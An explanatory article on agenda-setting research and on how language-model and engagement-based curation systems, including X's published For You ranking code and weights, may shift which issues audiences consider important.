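# How language models that rank and select content shape which issues people think important

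## What does it mean to set the agenda, and where do language models now do it?

Agenda-setting happens when people think an issue is more important because they see it often and prominently. The communication researchers Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw named this effect in 1972, when newspaper editors and television producers chose most of the public affairs coverage that people saw. Software now does much of this selection. Social networks order posts by predicting what each user will like or watch. More recently, language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have begun to label posts, order feeds, pick news sources and write summaries that many people read instead of the articles. A curation model is any model that selects, orders or summarises content for an audience.

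Whether such models change what people think important is a separate question from whether they are accurate or favour one party. For example, every item in a feed can be correct and fair to both sides while most of the items are about crime.

### One month of crime news

Take a city where crime stories normally fill 5% of the local news that residents see. In March the share rises to 20%, while the number of recorded crimes stays where it was. (The figures here are invented.)

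Salience means how prominent an issue is, either in news coverage or in people's minds. Researchers can measure the first by counting stories and the second by asking people. Pollsters usually ask for the most important problem facing the city or country, then rank the issues by how many people name each one. This ranking is the public agenda. Suppose a city's coverage of crime quadruples while its crime rate stays the same, and the share of residents who name crime rises from 8% in February to 14% in April. If the coverage caused the rise, this is agenda-setting. In real cities, the cause is harder to establish because crime rates rarely stay constant. A wave of burglaries would increase both coverage and worry, and editors may also print more crime stories because their readers already worry about crime.

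Priming is the effect by which a prominent issue gains weight when people judge leaders, parties or policies. Suppose residents rate the mayor 3 out of 10 on crime and 8 out of 10 on schools, and that their overall rating is a weighted average of the two:

overall rating = (weight of crime × 3) + (weight of schools × 8)

With weights of 0.3 on crime and 0.7 on schools, the mayor scores 6.5. A month of crime news might shift the weights to 0.6 and 0.4, which would lower the score to 5.0 even though residents still rate the mayor the same on both issues. If the coverage instead convinced residents that the mayor deserved a 2 on crime, that would be persuasion, which changes the ratings and not the weights.

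Framing is how a story presents an issue, regardless of how many stories cover it. The March coverage could describe the burglaries as the work of repeat offenders whom the courts released too early, or as a result of closing the city's youth clubs. Crime makes up 20% of the news either way, but readers will think of different causes and probably different remedies. A system that only orders posts can frame an issue by ranking some people's posts above others', and one that writes a summary also chooses the words.

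### How a recommender picks what to show

A recommender, the software that fills a feed, works in three steps. First, it gathers a candidate pool of items it could show a particular user. The pool contains recent posts from accounts the user follows and posts from strangers that resemble what the user has liked before. This step eliminates most posts, since a large platform has many millions of new ones and the pool may hold a thousand. Next, the recommender scores every item in the pool. Finally, it sorts the items by score, usually subject to other rules, such as a limit on consecutive posts from one account. Most users stop after a few dozen items, so few see a post in place 400.

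The main kinds of system differ in how they score items. Engagement ranking orders items by the predicted probability of actions such as likes, replies and viewing time. Language-model ranking orders them by a language model's assessment of their content, usually under written instructions. Either method can also be used for reranking, which means reordering items that another system has already selected.

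The same steps give a way to measure salience in a feed. Suppose the pool holds 1,000 posts, 50 of them about crime, and the user sees 20 posts, 4 of them about crime. Crime makes up 5% of the pool and 20% of the feed. Dividing the second share by the first gives an amplification ratio of 4. The pool serves here as the reference agenda, the distribution of issues against which one compares a feed or an answer, and the result depends heavily on that choice. If the city's newspapers gave crime 10% of their space, using them as the reference would give a ratio of 2. If the gathering step had already filled the pool with crime, a comparison with the pool would show no amplification, because crime was overrepresented before ranking began.

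### Where a language model enters

Language models now play five roles in this process, and the roles differ considerably in how much each lets the model choose among issues.

**The ranker built like a language model.** Language models are transformers, a type of neural network that is good at learning from sequences, such as text or a user's history of clicks. X's "For You" feed uses a transformer adapted from Grok, the language model of its sister company xAI, to predict likes, replies and similar actions. The transformer's design is similar to a chatbot's, but it predicts engagement, so the feed still uses engagement ranking under the definitions above.

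A language model acting as a **labeller** reads each item and attaches a judgement, such as a topic, a quality grade or a warning, which a separate ranker uses as one of its inputs. In 2024, for example, Pinterest's engineers described a search system in which a language model grades how well an image post matches a query, and a smaller, faster model learns from those grades and does the live ranking. The labeller has no access to users' finished feeds, which makes its influence hard to notice. If it files coverage of protests about policing under "crime", users whom the ranker classes as liking crime stories will get more of that coverage, and users who avoid crime stories will miss it.

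Some rankers follow instructions written in ordinary language. Someone states what the feed should favour, and the system orders posts to fit. On Threads, Meta's text-based network, users have been able since early 2026 to write a post that begins "Dear Algo" and says what they want more or less of, which changes their feed for three days. In that case the user names the topic, but a company could also write one instruction for everybody, such as to prefer informative posts. The model's criteria for what counts as informative would then apply to every issue and every user, though no user would have asked for this.

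**Chatbots that answer questions about the news**, such as ChatGPT, draw on whatever a web search returns and what the model learned in training. Their answer takes the place of a feed and is a few paragraphs long. A chatbot does more to set the agenda when someone asks what happened today than when they ask what the council decided about rents, because the first question leaves the model to pick the issues. Both kinds of question are common. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the Oxford research centre's yearly survey, reports that 42% of people who use chatbots for news ask follow-up questions, the most frequent use, and 35% use them to get the latest news.

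Elections are an in-between case. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Americans who used the chatbot to research their ballots before the November midterms. A voter who asks it to compare two candidates leaves open which issues to compare them on. If the answer covers taxes, abortion and crime but omits housing, the model has picked the issues the voter will use to judge the candidates. This is a situation where one would look for priming.

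**Some agents and digests raise topics unasked.** For example, OpenAI's Pulse, introduced in September 2025, has ChatGPT do research overnight based on the user's earlier conversations and present a set of cards in the morning. The company's newer personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web and send email without a fresh request each time. Of the five roles, this one comes closest to that of the old front-page editor, because the model chooses the issue as well as the order and wording, and the user may never learn what it left out.

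AI summaries in search engines straddle these roles. The user types a query, as with a chatbot, but many people who see the summary were looking for a list of links. Google's version, AI Overviews, could do most to set an agenda on news, but according to the Reuters Institute, Google switches it off for certain news queries, particularly on breaking or developing stories, and shows a row of publishers' articles instead. The summaries still appear for background questions about the same events.

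### How many people these systems reach

The largest chatbots have passed a billion users. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to a company figure from early December 2026 that DoNews relayed from Bloomberg in a Chinese brief, *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. OpenAI had put the weekly number at 900 million in February. During the earnings round covered by Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), Google's chief executive announced that the Gemini app had reached 1 billion users. Rijo (2026) points out in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that this is a monthly count, so it is a looser measure than OpenAI's. Google had already claimed more than two billion monthly users for AI Overviews in July 2025.

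The biggest social feeds are larger still (Meta reported 3 billion monthly Instagram users in September 2025), but X, Threads and Pinterest, the examples named above, each have hundreds of millions. Only some Threads users will ever write to its algorithm. Fewer people use agents. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports a nine-country survey in which 67% of respondents had used no AI agent in the past week and 14% had used one for a real task.

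Not everyone who uses a chatbot uses it for news. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) reports that across 48 markets, 10% of people use chatbots for news in a given week, up from 7% a year earlier. By comparison, 54% get online news from social and video networks and 51% from news organisations' own sites and apps. Only 1% call AI their main source of news. In the youngest group, 17% use chatbots for news, against 5% in the oldest. Use also varies by country. Tobitt (2026), in *Publishing trends for 2026*, lists 14% for South Korea, 6% for the United States and 4% for the United Kingdom.

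In the six countries that Simon and his colleagues have tracked since 2024, 51% of respondents use AI weekly and 9% use it for news, or a little more than one AI user in six. If the same proportion held for ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users, about 200 million people would get news from it. This estimate is rough because six countries are a poor sample of the world. The true figure could be much higher or lower, but it is probably closer to 200 million than to a billion.

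American surveys disagree about the trend. The Reuters Institute found no growth in chatbot use for news in the United States, the UK, France or Germany. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% of US adults get news this way at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025, based on a Pew Research Center survey from late August. The gap may be because Pew's survey was later and its question was looser than one about weekly use. In Pew's survey, 3% of respondents said "often" and 65% said "never". By comparison, one in five Americans, and 39% of adults under 30, regularly get news on TikTok, where the feed ranks mainly by engagement (Matsa, 2026, *1 in 5 Americans Regularly Get News on TikTok*).

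Far more people encounter a language model's choices without seeking them out. In the same August survey, 77% of US adults said they come across AI summaries in search results at least sometimes. The share who see them often or extremely often rose from 45% to 59% in a year, though Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, notes that people may simply have become better at noticing them. Simon found that 57% of respondents across nine countries had seen these summaries in the past week. He also found that 20% had seen a bullet-point AI summary on a news story. In that format, journalists have chosen the issue and the model only decides which parts of the article come first.

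In a late September poll of 2,140 people by the AP-NORC Center, 21% of US adults said they had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot in the midterms (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Fewer had used it or planned to use it to find out how to vote (12%) or to decide whom to vote for (10%). *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that when Pew asked in mid-October, 8% said they were using chatbots for information about the elections. Much of the gap between 21% and 8% is presumably people who had planned to use AI but had not, or who had looked something up once in the summer.

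How much chatbots could shape the public agenda depends partly on who uses them for news. The Reuters Institute finds that 18% of the heaviest news consumers do, against 7% of people who look at the news once a day. Heavy consumers see the same events covered in several other places, which should dilute a chatbot's emphasis. But in the 27 markets where the Institute asked, 9% of people used chatbots for news and 4% said they always or often clicked through to the original source, so fewer than half of users do so regularly. The rest will have to hear about any issue the answer leaves out somewhere else.

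## How good is the evidence that attention changes what people think important?

Experiments give good evidence that extra coverage of an issue can make people call it more important, at least for a few days. The evidence is weaker on how large the effect is in ordinary life and how long it lasts, and researchers still dispute whether coverage also changes how people judge politicians. Nearly all of the evidence comes from newspapers, television, news sites and social networks, and none of the experiments described here used a language model to choose the items. Applying the findings to curation models assumes that people react to a prominent issue in much the same way regardless of who or what made it prominent. One of the two main explanations of agenda-setting implies that this assumption is wrong.

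### Matching lists

During the 1968 presidential campaign, McCombs and Shaw asked 100 registered voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what concerned them most, regardless of what politicians were talking about. They chose voters who had not yet picked a candidate, expecting them to be the most open to campaign news. They also measured how much coverage each issue got in the newspapers, magazines and television news that reached the town. The ranking of issues by voter concern was almost identical to the ranking by coverage, with a correlation of about 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. Most later comparisons of this kind have found correlations of 0.5 or more.

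A correlation between two agendas cannot show which came first, or whether events drove both. The United States had riots, assassinations and a war that year, and voters could have worried about them without reading a newspaper.

The rankings also describe groups rather than individual voters. Suppose 40 voters name only foreign policy, 30 only crime, 20 only taxes and 10 only civil rights. The group's ranking could match the newspapers' exactly, although no voter named more than one issue. Short lists can also easily match by chance. Five issues have 120 possible orders, so two unrelated lists will be identical, or differ only by a swap of two neighbouring issues, about once in 24 tries.

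Following the two lists over several years helps somewhat. *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs* (Iyengar, Peters and Kinder, 1982) cites an analysis in which public concern about civil rights, Vietnam, crime and inflation rose and fell with national coverage over two decades. By contrast, the most sophisticated one-off comparisons had found only modest effects that varied with context. But a riot raises both coverage and concern in the same month, so even with years of data it is hard to separate the effect of the news from the effect of the events it covers.

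### What experiments add

If researchers randomly assign the coverage people see, neither readers' worries nor outside events can explain a difference between the groups. Iyengar and colleagues did this with television news in two experiments in New Haven, Connecticut, in late 1980 and early 1981. They paid residents $20 to come to a Yale office on six consecutive days. Participants filled in a questionnaire on the first day, and on each of the next four they watched what they believed was a recording of the previous evening's network news. The researchers had spliced in old stories about a chosen problem, usually cutting another story to make room. Participants filled in a second questionnaire a day after the last broadcast.

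In the first experiment, 13 people saw four stories about weaknesses in American defence, 18 minutes in all, and 15 people saw none. The group that saw the stories ranked defence sixth out of eight national problems before the broadcasts and second afterwards, while the control group's ranking of defence stayed about the same. In the second experiment, defence rose from sixth to fourth among viewers of defence stories, and pollution rose from fifth to second among viewers of pollution stories. Inflation stories had no such effect, but their viewers had already rated the importance of inflation at 18.5 out of 20 on average, which left almost no room for a rise.

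The changes in rank make the effect look larger than it was. On the underlying scale, which runs from 4 to 20, the first defence group finished 1.7 points above the control group after adjustment for starting scores, or about a tenth of the scale's range. The 72 participants also provide less evidence than 72 people randomised individually would, because the researchers randomised whole viewing sessions of five to ten people. Viewers chatted during the news, so one person's complaint about the army could have influenced everybody in the room. Another problem is that dropouts in the first experiment left the defence group watching at a different time of day from the control group.

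*How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas* (King, Schneer and White, 2017) reports a much larger experiment, conducted outside the laboratory. The researchers spent almost five years persuading 48 mostly small news outlets to cooperate, and 33 of them took part in the main experiments. In each run, two to five outlets wrote articles on one subject within a policy area such as immigration, climate or abortion. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks that they expected to be similar, flipped a coin to decide which week the articles would appear in, and used the other week as the control. They did this 35 times between October 2014 and March 2016.

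About three extra articles per run raised the number of Twitter posts in the policy area by 19.4% on the first day, and the effect faded to roughly zero by the sixth. Each run led to 13,166 extra posts in total, a 10.4% increase over the week's normal volume. The researchers report a 62.7% increase because they compare the week's extra posts with one normal day's volume. On the first day, 23.9% more people than usual posted about the policy area, so the rise did not come only from regulars posting more. King and colleagues found no clear differences by party, gender or region.

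These estimates are less precise than they look. Because each run was expensive, the researchers kept adding runs until the result reached statistical significance and then stopped. They say a rough confidence interval therefore runs from about zero to twice the estimate, or 0 to 39% for the first day. They also chose weeks when they expected little other news in the policy area, and many of the outlets, such as *The Nation* and *Truthout*, lean left. Most importantly for agenda-setting, they measured what people talked about, not what people thought important. Someone can post angrily about fracking after reading an article and still consider inflation the bigger problem.

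Feezell (2018), in *Agenda Setting through Social Media*, did ask how important people thought issues were. She studied people who came across political news on Facebook without looking for it. She randomly invited university students to one of two Facebook groups, each of which received about 50 stories over 75 days. Both groups got the same science and technology stories. One also got mainstream coverage of immigration, climate change, Ukraine and local crime, while the other got non-political stories instead.

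*What's True, and Fake, About the Facebook Effect*, a Behavioral Scientist article that Feezell co-wrote, gives the results for students who at first considered none of the four issues important. In the political group, 43% later considered at least one of them important, compared with 29% in the control group. Those 29% presumably heard about the issues elsewhere, so the difference attributable to the posts is 14 percentage points.

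The gap was wider among students with little interest in politics, at 46% against 24%, and there was no discernible difference among those with high interest. Similarly, in the Yale experiments, viewers who knew more about politics mentally argued with the stories more, and people who did so changed their priorities less. If this also holds for language models, people who seek out news from chatbots may be harder to influence than most, since heavy news consumers are overrepresented among them. An AI summary that appears above someone's search results is closer to Feezell's set-up, because the reader may have had no interest in the issue beforehand. However, Feezell sent posts through a Facebook group and did not change how Facebook ranked posts, whereas a later experiment on X compared ways of ordering the feed.

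*Agenda Setting by News and by the Audience* (Santia, Pingree and colleagues, 2022) reports a 12-day experiment on a news site that the researchers built. They varied how many real stories participants saw about three topics, and where stories about two other topics ranked in a sidebar of trending or recommended items. Both changes affected which issues people considered important, regardless of party. Emphasising racism against Black Americans in the sidebar also made people, especially Republicans, consider immigration more important. An audit that tracked only the promoted issue would miss an effect like this.

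### How to ask what is important

Most of these results depend on the wording of a survey question. The standard question, which Gallup has asked Americans for decades, is what they consider the country's most important problem. People answer in their own words, so the pollster does not suggest answers. But most people name only one or two problems, so when one issue gains mentions, others lose them. If a terrorist attack cuts the share naming schools from 12% to 5%, parents may still care about schools.

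The question also mixes how important an issue is with how much of a problem it is at the moment. Someone may think employment matters more than anything else and still not name it, because nearly everybody has a job. And because people answer on the spot, they may name whatever comes to mind first, which is often what the news covered that morning. A rise in mentions can therefore mean that people's priorities have changed or only that they remember the news.

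Researchers then have to turn the answers into numbers. Bryanov (2023), in *Delegating Issue Importance Judgments*, asked people to list the nation's problems in order and scored each issue by its place and the length of the list:

score = (number of problems listed − position + 1) / number of problems listed

An issue at the top of a person's list scores 1, and one left out scores 0. Oddly, the score also depends on the length of the list. Second place scores 0.5 in a list of two but 0.8 in a list of five, so a person can raise the second issue's score by adding three minor issues below it.

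Rating scales avoid competition between issues, because a person can rate several highly. The Yale researchers added up four ratings for each problem: how important it was, whether the government should do more about it even if that meant higher taxes, how much the person cared about it and how often they talked about it. This scale has a ceiling, as the inflation result showed. It also counts support for government action as part of importance, so someone who dislikes taxes could score low on a problem that worries them a lot.

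In a ranking task, people put a fixed list of issues in order, so they cannot rate everything as very important. But the results cannot include an issue missing from the researcher's list, and ranks do not measure how far apart issues are. A tiny change in opinion can therefore swap two issues with almost equal support, and a large change at the top of the list may leave every rank the same.

### Memory or inference?

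The older explanation of agenda-setting, called accessibility, is that repeated coverage makes an issue easier to recall, so it comes to mind first when a pollster asks about the country's problems. On this account, readers don't need a view about why the news covered the issue.

In agenda cueing, which Pingree and Stoycheff proposed in 2013, people notice that an issue is prominent, assume that whoever chose the stories thought it important, and adopt that judgement instead of forming their own. Whether they do so should depend on what the researchers call gatekeeping trust, the belief that journalists choose stories mainly for their importance to society. This differs from trusting the news to be accurate, since a reader can believe every word in a newspaper and still think its editors choose stories that sell. Pingree and Stoycheff contrast cueing with agenda reasoning, in which people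 find reasons in the coverage itself to consider an issue important.

Tests have given little support to the idea that accessibility alone explains the agenda-setting effect. Bryanov cites a 2007 study by Miller that measured accessibility directly and did not find that it produced the effect. In the Yale experiments, viewers who recalled more of the stories did not raise their importance ratings more. The correlations were −0.13 in the first experiment and −0.20 in the second, neither reliably different from zero. But remembering particular stories is not quite the same as having an issue at the front of one's mind, so the Yale result counts more against the idea that people learn facts and then revise their priorities than against accessibility.

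The most useful evidence for cueing comes from experiments that don't show people the articles. In work by Stoycheff and colleagues that Bryanov builds on, people who read that an issue came up often on Twitter became more likely to name it as important. The same statement about the news media had a larger effect.

Bryanov recruited 1,026 Americans online and kept the 785 who gave usable answers. Each saw screenshots of a Google News page with 24 headlines and could not open the stories. Six of the headlines were about one issue, either abortion or drug abuse. Afterwards, 10.8% listed the issue emphasised in their headlines among the nation's most important problems, and 4.6% listed the other issue. The headlines changed the answers of only a small minority, which is unsurprising because participants spent just a few minutes looking at screenshots.

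A label above the headlines described them as "top stories", "most viewed" or "recommended" by other users as important. The gap in importance scores between the emphasised and the omitted issue was 0.072 under "top stories", against 0.028 and 0.026 under the other two labels. The headlines came from the same set, so the gaps should have been equal if accessibility alone explained the effect. The effect also appeared concentrated among people with high gatekeeping trust. Among those who saw the "top stories" label, the gap was 0.114 for people with high trust and 0.030 for people with low trust. This difference by trust is only suggestive, because Bryanov used a one-tailed test that just reached significance (p = 0.048). A conventional two-tailed test would give a p-value of roughly 0.10.

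In a second test, Bryanov changed only the order. People saw headlines about both artificial intelligence regulation and cybersecurity, with one issue in the top four places and the other in the bottom four. Almost 32% then named the higher-placed issue as an important technology problem, and just over 31% named the lower one. Order could still matter in a real feed. Each screenshot showed only eight headlines, so everybody could see both issues. Moving an issue down a feed of a thousand posts removes it from most people's view, which is closer to his first test.

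The two explanations make different predictions about audiences who believe that a machine chose the items. If accessibility explains the effect, this belief makes no difference. Twenty posts about crime will make crime easier to recall whether the reader attributes the selection to an editor, an algorithm or nobody. Engagement ranking and language-model ranking will also have the same effect whenever they show the same posts.

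Under agenda cueing, the effect depends on how people think the machine chooses. Someone who believes that TikTok shows her whatever she tends to watch will infer little about the importance of crime from a run of crime videos. Someone who believes that a chatbot has read all of the day's news and picked the five most important stories has a reason to adopt its order. The chatbot's digest could change her priorities more than a social feed with the same stories. It could even influence her more than a newspaper if she thinks editors chase sales and the chatbot does not. Labeling a list "sorted by predicted clicks" should then weaken the effect, while labeling it "selected by AI for importance" should strengthen it.

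Bryanov's labels do not settle this, because "Top stories" on Google News suggests both an algorithm and the judgement of established publishers. He also acknowledges that attitudes to the platform could explain part of the result. A cleaner test would show everybody the same stories and vary only whether the page credits the selection to editors, an algorithm that predicts clicks, or a language model instructed to find important news.

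### Does attention change how people judge leaders?

The shift in weights that lowered the mayor's score in the crime example can also turn approval into disapproval. Take a voter who rates an incumbent +2 on the economy and −2 on immigration. If the economy has a weight of 0.6 in her overall verdict and immigration 0.4, the verdict is favourable:

(0.6 × 2) + (0.4 × −2) = +0.4

After weeks of news about immigration, the weights swap:

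(0.4 × 2) + (0.6 × −2) = −0.4

She now disapproves of the incumbent, though neither of her ratings has changed. In general, the verdict changes by the shift in weight times the difference between the two ratings, here 0.2 × (−2 − 2) = −0.8. If a voter rates the incumbent +2 on both issues, the difference is zero and priming has no effect. Loyal supporters and firm opponents tend to rate a politician similarly on every issue, so they should barely react, and any effect should come from people with mixed views.

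The Yale experiments also tested for priming. After the broadcasts, participants rated Jimmy Carter, who had just lost the presidency, on each problem and overall. In the second experiment, the correlation between his defence rating and his overall rating was 0.88 among viewers of defence stories and 0.53 among other participants. For pollution the figures were 0.63 and 0.42, and for inflation 0.63 and 0.39. So the inflation stories may have changed how people judged Carter even though they had not made people think inflation was more important.

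The first experiment's results were less consistent. Defence stories strengthened the link between Carter's defence rating and his overall rating (0.59 against 0.38) but weakened the link between his defence rating and his perceived competence (0.03 against 0.58). These correlations are very uncertain because the groups were so small. A value of 0.59 among 13 people is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to almost 0.9. Iyengar and Kinder continued this work in their book *News That Matters* (1987). In follow-up experiments that Iyengar and colleagues mention, priming was stronger when the stories presented the president as responsible for the problem.

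A political scandal then provided a test on a national sample. In November 1986, while interviews for that year's National Election Study were still under way, Americans learned that Reagan administration officials had secretly sold weapons to Iran and diverted the money to the Contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. In *Altering the Foundations of Support for the President Through Priming*, Krosnick and Kinder (1990) compared people interviewed before the disclosure with people interviewed after it. The later group's assessments of Reagan depended more on their opinions about intervention in Central America. Krosnick and Kinder found that this shift was larger among people who knew little about politics, and larger for judgements of Reagan's performance than of his character.

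The scandal was a real event with a national audience, unlike anything in the laboratory. But it also gave people new information about Reagan, so the amount of attention was not the only thing that changed. The earlier and later groups also consisted of different people, so the comparison cannot show how any one person's opinions changed.

That gap matters because something other than priming can produce the same pattern. A supporter of the incumbent who has hardly thought about immigration might tell a pollster that the country should issue more visas. She then learns from a month of coverage that the incumbent wants fewer visas, and she adopts his position. Her vote hasn't changed, but her view on immigration now agrees with it. If many voters do the same, the correlation between views on immigration and votes rises, just as it would under priming.

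Researchers can distinguish priming from people adopting their side's position by interviewing the same people before and after an issue becomes prominent. If priming is at work, the opinions people held on the issue beforehand should predict their later verdicts on parties or candidates better than they predicted the earlier ones. If people are adopting their side's position, those old opinions should predict the later verdicts no better. Lenz (2009), in *Learning and Opinion Change, Not Priming*, applied this kind of test to four cases that other researchers had attributed to priming. He found little evidence of priming and mostly found that people learned where parties or candidates stood on the newly prominent issue, then took the position of the side they already preferred.

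The laboratory studies have a similar weakness. At Yale, participants rated Carter both overall and on defence after they had seen the stories. A viewer who had always disliked him might have marked him down on defence once the news reminded her of the subject. The correlation between the two ratings would then rise because her overall opinion shaped her rating of him on defence. *Priming under Fire*, a 2014 article by the political scientists Austin Hart and Joel Middleton, examines this problem of reverse causality. A simple safeguard is to record people's ratings of a politician on each issue before showing them any news.

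One reply to Lenz is that both processes occur, for different kinds of opinion. Tesler (2014), in *Priming Predispositions and Changing Policy Positions*, argues that attention tends to prime attitudes people have already settled, while on less settled matters it leads them to change their opinions to fit what they already believe. Another reply concerns who can react at all, as the subtitle of *Issue Priming Revisited*, *Susceptible Voters and Detectable Effects*, suggests. The arithmetic above gives one reason to look at susceptible voters separately. If only people with mixed views can change their verdict, an average over the whole electorate will include many who could not have moved, and a real effect among the rest may be too small to detect in that average.

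The evidence for priming is therefore weaker than the evidence for agenda-setting, but a feed that promotes an issue could have political consequences under either account. If Krosnick and Kinder are right, the incumbent in the example would lose some voters who like his economic record if they saw more immigration news. If Lenz is right, he would gain or lose few votes, but his supporters and opponents would move further apart on immigration. On Tesler's account, the second outcome is more likely for a new issue that most people have not yet made up their minds about, such as rules for data centres.

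## How does ranking by a language model differ from ranking by predicted engagement?

Engagement ranking depends on what users do and how much weight the company gives each kind of action. A language model instead ranks content using a written instruction and whatever it learned in training about words such as "important". The person who writes the instruction can name specific issues in it, which an engagement formula doesn't allow.

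Many systems combine engagement ranking with a language model. X's For You feed is one, and X has published enough of its code to show what each part does.

### Inside the For You feed

In 2023 Twitter (now X) became the first major platform to publish its engagement formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* X has since replaced that system with one built around a single transformer. It released the new code in January 2026 and revised it in May, but did not publish the weights until August 13, as Antipov reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026), a Russian account of the release.

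When a user opens the feed, the system first collects candidate posts from two main sources, according to *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), the introduction X's engineers wrote for the code. One source supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows. The other searches posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. One neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, a second does the same for every post, and the system retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. It then drops duplicates, posts the user has already seen, and posts that come from blocked accounts or contain words the user has muted.

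It also drops old posts. Antipov gives the limit as 48 hours, but *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code that its author prepared with AI, reports different limits for different sources. Any such limit favours issues that produce new posts every day. A pension reform that takes a year to pass stays in the pool only while people keep posting about it.

Next, a model called Phoenix predicts whether this user would like each remaining post, reply to it, copy its link, mute its author, report it and so on. The August code has about sixty such predictions, including how many seconds the user will spend looking at the post. X ported Phoenix's transformer from Grok-1, a language model that xAI released openly in 2024, which is why people sometimes say that Grok ranks the feed. X's engineers mention reusing Grok's code, but not its knowledge of the world. While a chatbot's transformer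 predicts the next word from a sequence of words, Phoenix predicts the user's reaction to another post from a sequence of things the user did.

Phoenix apparently does not use the text of posts. In the version X released in January, its inputs are identifiers for the user, the posts and their authors, plus the user's past actions and where in the app they happened. Hash functions assign each identifier to a few rows of learned numbers, so that a huge number of identifiers can share a table of limited size. The system loads each post's text for other purposes, such as checking for muted words. The August release contains a fuller version of Phoenix, which may use more inputs.

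A model of this kind has no category for crime, but it can still learn that someone likes crime clips, because the same people tend to watch them and the same accounts tend to post them. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* reports that German experts who commented on X's code for the Science Media Center thought the model had learned its priorities from content that attracts attention, without anyone specifying them.

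### The score

The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = sum of (weight of an action × probability that this user takes it)

X revises the weights often. *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), a marketing agency's reading of the code, gives the August figures below. Users reported the December figures from that week's release.

| Predicted action | August 2026 | Early December 2026 |
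|---|---|---|
| Copying the link | 20 | 20 |
| Replying to a mutual follow | 20 | 20 |
| Sending by direct message | 5 | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 | 4 |
| Liking | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Clicking | 0.4 | 0.274 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Tapping "not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Reporting | −234 | −234 |

X's weights apply to the predicted probabilities that one viewer will like or report a post, not to counts of what other people have done. X added a comment to the code to clarify this after the August release, when many people divided the report weight (234) by the like weight (0.5) and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like. If a typical post has a 3% chance of a like and a 0.003% chance of a report, the chance of a like adds 0.015 to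 its score and the chance of a report subtracts 0.007.

Now take one user and two posts, with invented probabilities. The first post is a clip of a robbery at a petrol station. The user has a 6% chance of liking it, a 1% chance of copying the link and a 0.2% chance of tapping "not interested". The second explains a plan to raise the pension age, and its probabilities are 3%, 0.2% and 0.1%. With the December weights, and leaving all other actions aside:

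crime clip = (0.708 × 0.06) + (20 × 0.01) − (55.72 × 0.002) ≈ 0.131

pensions post = (0.708 × 0.03) + (20 × 0.002) − (55.72 × 0.001) ≈ 0.006

The clip scores more than twenty times as high, mostly because people are more likely to share it. The calculation has no term for crime or pensions.

A change in the weights can still move attention between issues. With the August weights, the clip would have scored 0.144 and the pensions post 0.012. Later revisions cut the clip's score by 9% and the pensions post's by about half, because the "not interested" penalty cancels a larger share of the pensions post's positive score. Suppose the pool also contains a cat photo with probabilities of 1.5%, 0.01% and 0.005%. It would have ranked below the pensions post in August, with a score of 0.007, but ranks above it in December, with a score of 0.010. Whoever raised the penalty was probably trying to reduce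 unwanted posts and may not have thought about pensions.

Viewing time could reverse the order of the two main posts. In August each predicted second was worth 0.004. If that weight still holds, and the code does not rescale the seconds first, 30 seconds on the pensions explainer would add 0.12 and 8 seconds on the clip would add 0.032. The explainer would then total 0.126 and the clip 0.163. Raising the weight to 0.006 would put the explainer ahead, with 0.186 to the clip's 0.179. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026), Elon Musk, X's owner, announced work in October 2026 on better predictions of viewing time and of whether people finish a post, but X has not explained how much these will count.

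### Why the score cannot balance a feed

Phoenix scores each candidate post using the user's history but not the other candidates, so a post gets the same score whatever else is in the pool. X's engineers chose this design to make scores consistent and reusable. For three minutes after a request, the system can build a refreshed feed from up to 750 stored scores instead of running the model again.

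As a result, the score cannot account for how many other crime posts the user is about to see. Suppose the pool holds forty robbery clips from forty different accounts, all with the probabilities above. Each scores 0.131, whether it would be the first crime post in the feed or the thirtieth. A feed on X has 35 posts, so if posts were ranked by score alone, the clips would fill the feed and the pensions post would rank forty-first.

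Several adjustments follow the scoring, and two of them do depend on the rest of the list. The first limits repeated posts by one author. The author's nth post keeps this fraction of its score:

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5^(n − 1)

The second post from the same account keeps 62.5% of its score, the third keeps 43.75%, and no post drops below 25%. This would hurt pensions coverage if most of it came from one specialist newspaper, but it would not affect forty clips from forty accounts.

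The second adjustment reduces similarity among roughly the top 150 posts. The system weighs each post's score against its resemblance to the others, using a setting of 0.65 on a scale where 1 would mean that only the score counts. This might remove many of the robbery clips, depending on whether X's measure of similarity treats two robberies as alike, which can't be determined by reading the code. It could also remove one of two good posts about the pension plan. The adjustment sets no target for any issue's share of the feed.

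Other rules concern who posted. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75% of their score, and a little-seen post from a small account may rise to about fifteenth place. *X published the real rules of reach* also lists a "topic out-of-network factor" of 0.5 without explaining it. The name suggests that it lowers the scores of posts that reach the user through a topic instead of an account. If so, it would be the published setting closest to a term for issues, though a uniform reduction would treat crime and pensions alike.

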